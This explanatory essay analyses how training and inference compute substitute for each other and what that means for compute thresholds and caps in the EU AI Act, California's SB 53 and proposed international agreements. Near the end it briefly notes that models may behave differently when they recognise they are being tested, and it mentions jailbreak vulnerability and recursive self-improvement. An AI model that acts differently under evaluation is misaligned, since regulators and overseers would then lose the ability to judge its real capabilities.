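Shrinking the model from 30 billion to 15 billion parameters raises the training cost by about 21% and halves the cost of every token served. The developer recovers the extra cost after serving about 3.4 trillion tokens, which takes 34 days at the rate Altman gave. Halving the model again more than doubles the training cost and takes about 55 trillion tokens to pay off, or a year and a half at the same rate. It also requires nearly five times as much text, which the developer may not have.

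Which of the three models uses the least total compute therefore depends on how much people will use it. The largest uses the least if it serves one trillion tokens, but at 100 trillion the smallest does, using about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP compared with 6.5 × 10^24 for the largest.

Longer reasoning has the same effect as more customers, because the break-even point depends on the total number of tokens generated. A model that writes 30 times as many tokens per answer reaches that point after a thirtieth as many answers. So heavier use of inference can lead a developer to spend more on pretraining, even though inference can replace pretraining in principle. Repeated sampling further strengthens the case for more pretraining, as Roberts and colleagues show with a joint model of training and sampling.

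Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that overtraining can cut inference compute by at most a factor of five, and that doing so takes about 16 times as much training compute. Epoch AI reproduces these estimates. Once a developer reaches that limit, further growth in demand raises spending on inference without making more training worthwhile. Epoch AI predicts comparable spending on training and inference, and it considers this limit the most plausible reason the prediction could fail.

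### Does longer reasoning leave a lasting bill?

Ord sees a problem in shifting from pretraining to inference, because it replaces a one-time cost with one that recurs on every query. If a developer spends another $10 million on training and the model answers a billion queries, the training adds one cent per query, and less as usage grows. If the improvement instead comes from writing ten times as many tokens, every query costs ten times as much, however many users there are. Ord thinks RL scaling gives poor returns and works mainly by making longer outputs useful, so he expects further progress to add a lasting cost to each query.

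Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and that users pay for those steps every time. But it disputes that this cost will stay high, because the price of reaching a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Ord compared models that were state of the art at release, which leaves out how much cheaper the same capability becomes afterwards.

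In April 2025, for example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year. At the faster rate of tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

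Better models, software and chips all contribute to the fall. Newer models can match older ones with fewer parameters or shorter reasoning, and software generates each token more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

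Some of these savings come from spending more on training. Epoch AI notes that models are getting better at problems they must solve without writing out any reasoning, which could reduce the number of tokens they need. This improvement doesn't seem to come from RL and may require larger models. If it does require them, pretraining compute is replacing inference compute, and part of the cost has moved from answering users' queries to training the model.

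The price may also stop falling this fast. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent, however its developer trains it. Small models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured fall in price may be larger than the real one.

Epoch AI's evidence counters Ord's argument for any fixed task, but not for users who always want the newest capability. Suppose the hardest tasks AI can do need ten times as much inference each year, while the price of a given capability falls by a factor of five. Last year's tasks become much cheaper, but the cost of doing the newest ones still doubles every year. A company may still pay $50,000 for a task if having people do it would cost more.

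### Turning inference into training

Distillation, or training on a model's outputs, can replace compute used on every query with compute used once, in training. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters makes 50 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each question, and a checker picks the best. Each answer takes 10^17 FLOP. Answering a million practice questions this way takes 10^23 FLOP, and training the model on the chosen answers takes another 6 × 10^21. If the model can then answer equally well on its first attempt, each query takes a fiftieth as much compute.

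The developer recovers the compute spent on training after about 1.1 million queries. This break-even point is close to the number of practice questions because answering a practice question takes about as much compute as answering a customer the old way. The estimate assumes that the model learns a skill that carries over to new questions, but it may learn that skill only partly. RL works similarly, because a model that makes many attempts in training needs fewer in use.

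Distillation also makes it harder to separate inference from training. In the example, about 94% of the compute for distillation went into generating answers, which is computationally the same as inference. But the developer does this once, however many customers the model has, so all of it counts toward T in the cost formula. Leaving it out would understate the compute needed to cut inference per query fiftyfold.

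Some of the compute behind a model may even come from another company. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. The inference ran on Anthropic's models, so MiniMax's training run would include only the compute for learning from the results.

A company that learns from the leaders in this way should need fewer experiments and could put more of its R&D compute into final training runs. MiniMax's 23% share fits that prediction, but Z.ai, another follower, is close to OpenAI's 10%. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, although this is a lower bound because its R&D total still includes their development.

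## What does the elasticity imply for a limit on training compute?

If σ is below 1, a cap on training compute sets an upper limit on the capability developers can reach by adding other inputs, whereas if σ is 1 or more, it only makes capability more expensive. Most current laws use training compute to select models for closer scrutiny rather than to cap training. This approach can fail at any σ, because it only works if the models with the most training compute are also the most capable.

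### Caps and triggers

Under the EU's AI Act, training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP triggers extra duties, but the developer may still train and sell it. A cap forbids training runs above a set amount of compute. Caps appear mostly in proposals for international agreements, some of which also include thresholds that trigger extra duties. In Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, for example, an international agency sets limits on computation, and developers above a lower threshold must follow shared standards for training and running AI. Proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

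A cap set too low forbids useful models and one set too high may allow a dangerous one, whereas a trigger set too low causes some unnecessary paperwork. A cap's designers therefore need to know how much a developer at the compute limit could achieve with unlimited amounts of every other input.

### A cap with one free input

This example uses the constant-elasticity form with equal weights (a = 0.5) and a hypothetical law that caps training compute, T, at one unit but does not limit the other input, I. Without the cap, a developer could build a system with 100 units of each input, which would have an output of 100. The table shows how much I a developer under the cap needs to match the output of that system, or of a smaller one with 10 units of each.

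| σ | I needed for an output of 10 | I needed for an output of 100 | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 361 | No limit |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 222 | About 2 million | 512 |
| 0.75 | Impossible | Impossible | 8 |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible | 2 |

(An output of 100 means as much as 100 units of each input produce, not a model that is a hundred times as intelligent.)

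If both inputs cost the same per unit, the balanced system costs 200 units in total. The capped developer pays 1.8 times as much at σ = 2 and about 50 times as much at σ = 1. The higher cost may delay developers or keep small groups out, but a government or large company that wants the result badly enough can pay it.

At σ = 0.75 or 0.5, no budget is large enough. ρ is negative at both values, so I^ρ shrinks towards zero as I grows, and output approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ).

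In the row for σ = 0.9, output can still grow to 512 times its starting level, so a σ below 1 doesn't guarantee a useful cap. The ceiling would be even higher at the values just below 1 that published formulas imply for RL. If a cap holds in practice, it will more likely be because extra RL or inference stops helping at some point, where σ falls to about zero. That point depends on the task, and comes much earlier for medical conversations than for programs with machine-checked proofs.

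A cap also weakens as training methods improve, whatever σ is. Suppose better algorithms and text triple the effectiveness of each training FLOP every year. The capped unit is worth three units after one year and nine after two. The ceiling passes 100 after about 2.3 years at σ = 0.75, and after about 3.6 years at σ = 0.5. Even if the inputs only work in fixed proportions, the capped developer can match the balanced system after 4.2 years. At σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, one year of progress cuts the I needed from 10,000 units to about 3,300. Progress that only makes I more effective has a smaller effect when σ is below 1, because it reduces the I needed to approach the ceiling but doesn't raise the ceiling.

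### MIRI's proposed cap

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, has drafted a cap with these problems in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models but couldn't post-train them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

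MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers only find out what a model can do after training it, which may be too late. They can, however, estimate its training compute in advance. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. The 10^24 FLOP limit is deliberately cautious and is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

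MIRI's draft counts RL and fine-tuning as training, which answers an objection that Kaplan raised in December 2026. According to The Rupture Brief, he argued that if governments or labs capped pretraining alone, labs would scale up RL instead, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". Under the draft, a developer could move compute from pretraining to RL but couldn't increase the total. Developers already choose the mix that works best for them, so being free to choose it under a cap would gain them little.

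Kaplan's objection applies more strongly to OpenAI's proposal. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Pachocki suggests pretraining loss as the measure for such limits. An advantage of limiting loss rather than FLOP is that better text and algorithms don't loosen the limit, because they lower the loss too. But a limit on loss would not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, since the difference between them arose after pretraining.

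MIRI's draft leaves inference unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could keep running these with unlimited inference. The ceiling would therefore depend on the best model trained before the agreement, which might have used a hundred times as much training compute as the cap allows. Scher and colleagues write that if an existing model could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive. They give this as a reason to stop early.

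To slow technical progress, the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and MIRI adds that more recent data suggest it falls much faster. Monitored training runs could use only methods from an approved list. But the draft's definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting, so better scaffolding may escape the restrictions.

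Without restrictions on research, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and a lower cap is harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, then after four years about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP would achieve what took 10^24 at the start. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100 chips could supply that in nine days. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the required compute shrinks. Satellites reliably detect data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A centre with 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so enforcing even MIRI's initial cap would depend on tracking chips by other means, such as sales records and inspections.

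### Why a trigger can fail at any σ

A trigger only has to separate stronger models from weaker ones, so its success depends on the mixes of inputs that developers choose. Suppose a law applies above 10 units of training compute, and σ is 0.5. One developer combines 12 units of training with 2 of the other input, for an output of 3.4, and has to comply. Another uses 8 units of each, for an output of 8, and doesn't. The law applies only to the weaker model, even though substitution is difficult. If substitution were impossible, the gap would be wider, with outputs of 2 and 8. Yet even at σ = 2, where substitution is easier, a trigger would work perfectly if every developer used the inputs in the same ratio.

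Training compute was a fairly good guide to capability when most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, and their models answered without long reasoning. It became a worse guide once models began to differ in that ratio and in how long they reasoned. For instance, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but is clearly more capable.

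A high σ makes it easier to avoid a trigger on purpose, but a developer just above the threshold may not need that, because small cuts in training compute are easy to offset at almost any σ. The rate of exchange between inputs at today's mix therefore matters more for a trigger, and the point where substitution stops matters more for a cap.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example of what he calls "threshold decoupling". DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This is good evidence that a very capable model can stay below a threshold, but weaker evidence that inference replaced training. Both models reason at length, so long reasoning alone can't explain why R1 matched o1. Better training methods are a more likely explanation, and they would let very capable models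 stay below a threshold even if no input could replace another.

### Inference during use and during training

Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the inference that customers pay for when they use a model has very different consequences from the inference that developers use to train a better one.

Suppose base models barely improve, and the newest systems instead use 100 times as much inference compute per task. With the same chips, a company can then run only a hundredth as many copies at once, so a new model has less immediate effect. The first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than hiring people to do it. That would give governments and safety researchers a chance to study the systems before they are widely used.

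Open-weight models would also matter somewhat less, because anyone who downloads one still has to pay for the inference, as does a thief who steals a closed model's parameters. Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few answers, such as instructions for a biological weapon, and can spend heavily on each, because more models would be good enough for them.

A large pretraining run usually needs one enormous data centre, but companies can spread inference over many sites, so governments would learn less about frontier AI by watching the largest data centres. Ord also expects chip export controls to become less effective, along with rules that make cloud companies identify their customers.

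His example for thresholds is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. A rule of thumb in his earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives nearly the same answer:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Four orders of magnitude of inference count as 2.8 of pretraining, which raises 10^24 to about 6 × 10^26. The exchange rate in this formula is constant, so σ is exactly 1, and no cap on training could set an upper limit on capability. But Ord doesn't think the substitution continues forever. He notes that performance often levels off after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference, although developers keep finding ways to use more.

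Ord has also become more cautious about what follows for the law. In February 2025, he wrote that a rapid shift to inference during use would "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. By October, he thought the shift could undermine the thresholds, but that regulators needn't abandon them because the most capable models would probably still use a lot of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar position in the more recent literature, that thresholds are still useful for a first screening but aren't enough alone. One problem with also counting customers' inference, as Ord pointed out in the earlier version, is that the law would then depend on how someone uses a model as well as on which model it is.

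If developers use the extra inference during training, the effects on governance are less clear. A reasoning model might write good text for pretraining the next base model, in which case pretraining would grow again and thresholds would work much as before. Developers could also distill repeatedly, each time training a model to match what it could previously do only with extra inference.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in this way. It searched through many possible continuations before each move, learned to predict the move the search would choose, and then searched again with better judgement. After 40 days, its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. Without any search, the final model was rated 3,055, which is professional strength. Training had therefore captured much of the benefit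 of searching, but search at inference time still added more than 2,000 points.

Ord thinks such a cycle could greatly speed up progress in language models. But when he wrote, he had seen no lab use it successfully for them, and he took that as a reason for doubt.

Because this inference takes place during training, it counts towards the EU's threshold. The developer is adding to the regulated input, not replacing it, so σ doesn't matter here. Ord is concerned about timing, because the threshold leads to oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could therefore build a much stronger model and use it internally without outsiders knowing. He thinks it would be valuable to make companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

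### Does inference break MIRI's limits?

Ruiloba Portilla analyzed test scores, partly as a reply to Ord, and found that extra inference during use weakens the proposed limits but doesn't make them ineffective. This is because scores level off as inference increases, and models with more training compute do better at any token budget. He was a fellow with MIRI's technical governance team, but his conclusions aren't necessarily MIRI's.

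His exchange rate supports Ord more than he suggests. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, closing the gap between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP would take about 16,000 times as much inference, close to Ord's 10,000. His real objection to Ord's example is that the performance of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would level off long before it used that much inference.

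Ruiloba Portilla describes the trade-off curves as L-shaped. Inference and training can replace each other in the middle of the curve but hardly at all along the arms, where σ is close to zero. If the curves keep that shape, MIRI's cap would limit capability even with unlimited inference. But he finds that newer models can usually benefit from more tokens before their performance levels off, so the limit is moving. His data are too sparse to show whether the exchange rate between training and inference is changing as well. They also don't cover repeated sampling, which can keep helping for much longer when a computer can check the answers.

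He finds Ord's argument about inference during training harder to dismiss. For a given score, the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad set of benchmarks, has fallen by a median factor of about 73 a year, so developers can generate long reasoning for training much more cheaply than before. This makes the AlphaGo Zero approach more affordable for language models, but it isn't evidence that anyone is using it.

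That approach could also expose a gap in MIRI's draft, in which Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Compute used for self-play counts towards the run's total, but compute that an existing model used beforehand to write training text might not. If it doesn't, a new model could stay under 10^24 FLOP while depending on far more compute than that.

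### What regulators lose when pretraining matters less

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that pretraining made AI unusually easy to regulate. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so governments can see who is preparing one. Scaling laws let them roughly predict how capable the resulting model will be. Only a few big companies can afford such runs, so rules aimed at those companies don't affect most other people.

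He uses "pretraining frontier" to mean the highest capability that companies can reach through pretraining alone, given limits on data and money. If the leading companies got stuck there, they would need fewer of the chips best suited to pretraining. Chips would then become cheaper, and other companies would catch up. Further progress might come from new ideas, which are much harder for regulators to predict or monitor than a large training run.

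How serious this would be depends partly on σ. If σ is low, many companies can reach the frontier, but none can get far beyond it without more pretraining. If σ is high, they can go further, and it matters how. RL and inference also take large amounts of compute, so the companies with the most chips could stay ahead and regulators could still track the chips. Caputo allows for this, and suggests that governments might count compute of every kind and have cloud companies report unusually heavy inference. An algorithmic improvement that needs little compute would be much harder to detect.

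OpenAI's base models began improving quickly again in 2026, so the stall that Caputo discussed in early 2025 was at most temporary at OpenAI. His argument about predictability has held up better, since regulators who knew only the pretraining loss of GPT-4o and o1 would have wrongly expected them to be about equally capable.

### A leading lab and a thousand-dollar budget

Small developers might also catch up while the leaders keep scaling. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson make this case in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both get 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar each year, and algorithms that make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective. Their loss depends on effective compute, C:

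L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

A budget of $1,000 buys about 10^20 FLOP at the start. With these numbers, the gap between the two losses grows to about 0.20 in a little over three years, then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the leader has about 340,000 times as much compute, but both losses are approaching the same floor of 1.7, so the extra compute reduces loss very little.

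The result comes from diminishing returns to compute, so it would hold even if σ were zero and one input couldn't replace another. It is still a problem for rules triggered by training compute. After ten years, the $1,000 model would use only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the thresholds in the EU or California, but matching it with the original algorithms would take nearly 10^26 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from becoming widely available. They see a "governance window" while the gap is wide, when rules can focus on a few large developers.

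Their argument extends to inference only because they assume a σ of 1 between training and inference. If σ is lower, a small model's performance levels off sooner than a large one's as inference compute increases, and the leader keeps an advantage on hard problems no matter how much inference compute the small developer buys.

The argument's weakest step is inferring capability from loss, because models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly after RL. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their results apply to RL and synthetic data, which can teach a model skills that it wouldn't learn by imitating human text. They also point out that a tiny advantage can decide a contest, as in a race. They assume that both developers have the same algorithms, but Caputo notes that leading companies now publish less of their research. If the best methods stay secret, small developers will catch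 up more slowly than estimated here.

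## Which compute do the laws count, and what else could they measure?

The EU and California count reinforcement learning (RL) as well as pretraining towards their thresholds, so a developer can't get under them just by moving compute from pretraining to RL. But they don't count the inference compute that customers use, and their thresholds don't adjust automatically as training methods improve. By late 2026, better methods had become a serious problem for the thresholds. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less compute to train than California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

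### The EU's running total

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company responsible for the model must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also impose these duties for a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results or number of users. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine companies from August 2026.

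The compute total is cumulative. Recital 111 of the Act lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. RL also counts, because the recital's general wording covers any activity meant to improve the model before deployment. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run as part of the same model's development, so successive rounds of RL add to the total.

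Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use 9 × 10^24 FLOP of RL on that model, about two and a half times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, without taking on a provider's duties.

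### The American thresholds

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models trained with more than that many operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order didn't specify whether post-training counted. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

California kept the number in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and defined what counts toward it. The official definitions, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." by the developer. They don't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and RL, and another 5 × 10^25 to generate training text. The total is 1.3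 × 10^26 by the EU's method, but if California leaves out the text generation, it is 8 × 10^25 and the model falls below the threshold.

SB 53 also classifies developers by compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also, with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, developers that meet only the compute test must provide a high-level transparency report.

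The laws in New York and Illinois follow California's pattern, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, amended to bring it closer to SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the act applies the same $500 million revenue test and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

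The table shows how the rules treat each way of improving a model without more pretraining. The California column also applies to New York's amended law and, broadly, to Illinois's.

| Source of improvement | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US order of 2023 (rescinded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL and fine-tuning by the developer | Counted | Counted | Not specified |
| Generating synthetic training text | Counted | Not mentioned | Not specified |
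| RL and fine-tuning by another company | Creates duties above a third of the original compute | Creates duties only if that company itself uses more than 10^26 FLOP | Not specified |
| Inference compute in use | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Tools and scaffolding | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Better text and algorithms | No automatic adjustment | No automatic adjustment | No automatic adjustment |

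California's entry for outside companies follows from its definition of a frontier developer, which must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, a company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and adds a little RL isn't a frontier developer, although the resulting model is a frontier model.

### Claude models under the threshold

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the disclosure. He wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, often far less. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes the statement alongside Kaplan's article on pretraining loss. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, adds that McCandlish later clarified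 that the figure includes post-training and RL.

The figure includes RL, so Anthropic can't have got under the threshold just by relabelling some of its pretraining compute. Replacing pretraining with RL may still have helped, because a FLOP of RL can improve a model more than a FLOP of pretraining when the model has had little RL. Longer reasoning at inference may also have helped, and the total excludes that compute.

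According to 机器之心, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have driven so much of the recent progress that total training compute is a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run, even with no limits on the pace of its research. Compute would still be perhaps its most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it.

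Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2026.

### Which companies and models fall outside?

The disclosure changes little under the EU's Act. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP is under California's threshold but has six times the compute of the EU's. To fall below the EU's threshold, a Claude model would have to use less than a tenth of the compute McCandlish gives as an upper limit. The phrase "far less" could cover that, perhaps for the smaller models. The Act also counts synthetic data generation, which McCandlish's figure may not include.

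Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer under California's law. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and one training run above 10^26 FLOP is enough to meet the compute test, even if the company never releases the model. McCandlish's statement covers "most" models released in 2026, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. A run that has only begun also counts if the developer intends it to pass the threshold. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model, and Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

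Some of Anthropic's models may still fall outside SB 53's requirements for frontier models. A large frontier developer must cover its frontier models in its framework and publish transparency reports when it releases them. A Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP isn't a frontier model by that definition, however capable it is. Whether a model counts as one could depend on how Anthropic made it. If the company continued training an earlier model, the earlier compute counts towards the total. If it trained a new model on the earlier one's outputs, the definition doesn't clearly include any of the earlier model's compute.

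The same reasoning applies to New York's law, and probably to Illinois's. The training-compute threshold in the rescinded federal order wouldn't have required Anthropic to report most of its 2026 models.

The larger risk for the state laws is that a company could keep every run below 10^26 FLOP and have no obligations under SB 53, even with billions of dollars in revenue. Critics cited in Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* worry that companies will deliberately stay just below the threshold. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, companies may stay below it without trying. In SB 53's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

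The disclosure also matters for international limits. backslashN discusses Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in training methods, assuming that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the plan assumed.

Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the newest methods are three times as efficient, so matching that model would still take 10^26 FLOP. That may be true today, but another threefold gain would reduce the requirement to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

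### Lower the number or count more?

The simplest fix is a lower threshold. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 for large developers. If efficiency triples every year, this tenfold reduction offsets only about two years of progress. But the revenue test makes a low threshold less of a burden, because it would still exempt small companies and university groups from the main duties.

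A threshold of 10^25 would still not cover DeepSeek-R1. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that SB 53 did not cover DeepSeek's models, even though the US government found in tests that they were far more vulnerable than similar American models to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules).

The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour compute over most alternatives, but they don't include whether the test still identifies the most capable models when developers change their mix of inputs. The department can consider that under its broader instruction that the definition should apply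 to frontier models.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would be a modest improvement. Developers know how much synthetic data they generate, and the EU already counts this compute. Counting it would also stop developers from keeping compute out of the total by having one model write the next one's training text.

The compute customers use for inference is much harder to include because, as Ord pointed out, the total would depend on how each customer uses the model. Suppose a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. By his rule of thumb, a customer who uses a thousand times the normal amount of inference gets the equivalent of a model trained with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, while the figure for a customer who asks for a recipe stays at 3 × 10^25. The developer couldn't know before training which total would apply.

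Adding up all customers' inference would make the measure worse, because a small model that answers billions of easy questions could have a much larger total than a stronger model that a company uses only for secret research. A rule about inference makes more sense for individual jobs, as in Caputo's suggestion about reports from cloud companies.

### Tests based on company size

Companies can't avoid a revenue threshold by replacing pretraining compute with something else. A company with $2 billion in revenue exceeds a $500 million threshold whether its models rely on pretraining, RL or long reasoning. Outsiders can check revenue from company accounts, and including affiliates' revenue makes it harder to get under the threshold by splitting up a company.

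Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers would not meet the revenue test. A company whose revenue grew from $400 million last year to $4 billion this year would not meet it until the next calendar year. A revenue test alone would also cover supermarkets, so a second test is needed to identify AI developers. In SB 53, that second test is training compute, so the law doesn't cover a company whose training runs all stay below 10^26 FLOP, however high its revenue.

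Spending on AI research and development (R&D) would be a better measure, since it covers experiments and unreleased models as well as the final training run. Shifting money between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) wouldn't change the total. But companies can reclassify R&D spending more easily than revenue, and cheaper training would eventually let capable developers fall below a spending threshold too.

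A California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would instead cap the share of their compute that the five fastest-moving labs devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker announced the bill in December 2026.

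Such a cap could apply equally to pretraining, RL and the inference that AI researchers use inside a lab. It would therefore be harder to avoid by switching from one use of compute to another than a limit on training runs. But because the cap limits a share, the amount allowed grows with the lab's total compute. A lab capped at 40% of 100 units could use 40. If its total grew fourfold in a year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, it could use 160. Officials would also have to decide whether a model that fixes a bug in training software is doing ordinary engineering or improving its successor.

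### Capability tests and limits on growth

A law could regulate models by what they can do, regardless of the inputs that produced them. The same duties would then apply to two models that are equally good at finding software vulnerabilities, even if one took a hundred times as much pretraining compute. Such a rule wouldn't depend on how easily other inputs can replace pretraining compute, because it would measure capability directly.

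Tests need a working model, which someone could already steal or use internally. This drawback led MIRI to prefer a limit on compute. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. A test required only before release would not cover the internal model.

Test conditions also affect the result. In the same figures, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in their public one, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Since extra inference can raise scores a lot, a regulator would have to test each model with about as much inference and scaffolding as a determined user might give it. Otherwise, users could add more of either and get capabilities the test missed. Models may also behave differently if they recognise that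 they are being tested.

Members of Congress have proposed federal versions of this approach. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, which adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, and a new SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy. Transformer's later article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) also covers Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model. All three bills would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law as of 4 December 2026.

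The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in restricting capability growth, since it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities increase. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help them evaluate models that are never released to the public. Most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

A limit on capability growth requires an index that does more than rank models. If the limit is five points a year, five points must represent roughly the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index can't guarantee that. A five-point limit is also only slightly larger than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A limit of 20 points over two years would be easier to enforce than one of two points per release, but it would leave more time for a sudden jump.

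### Limits on pretraining loss

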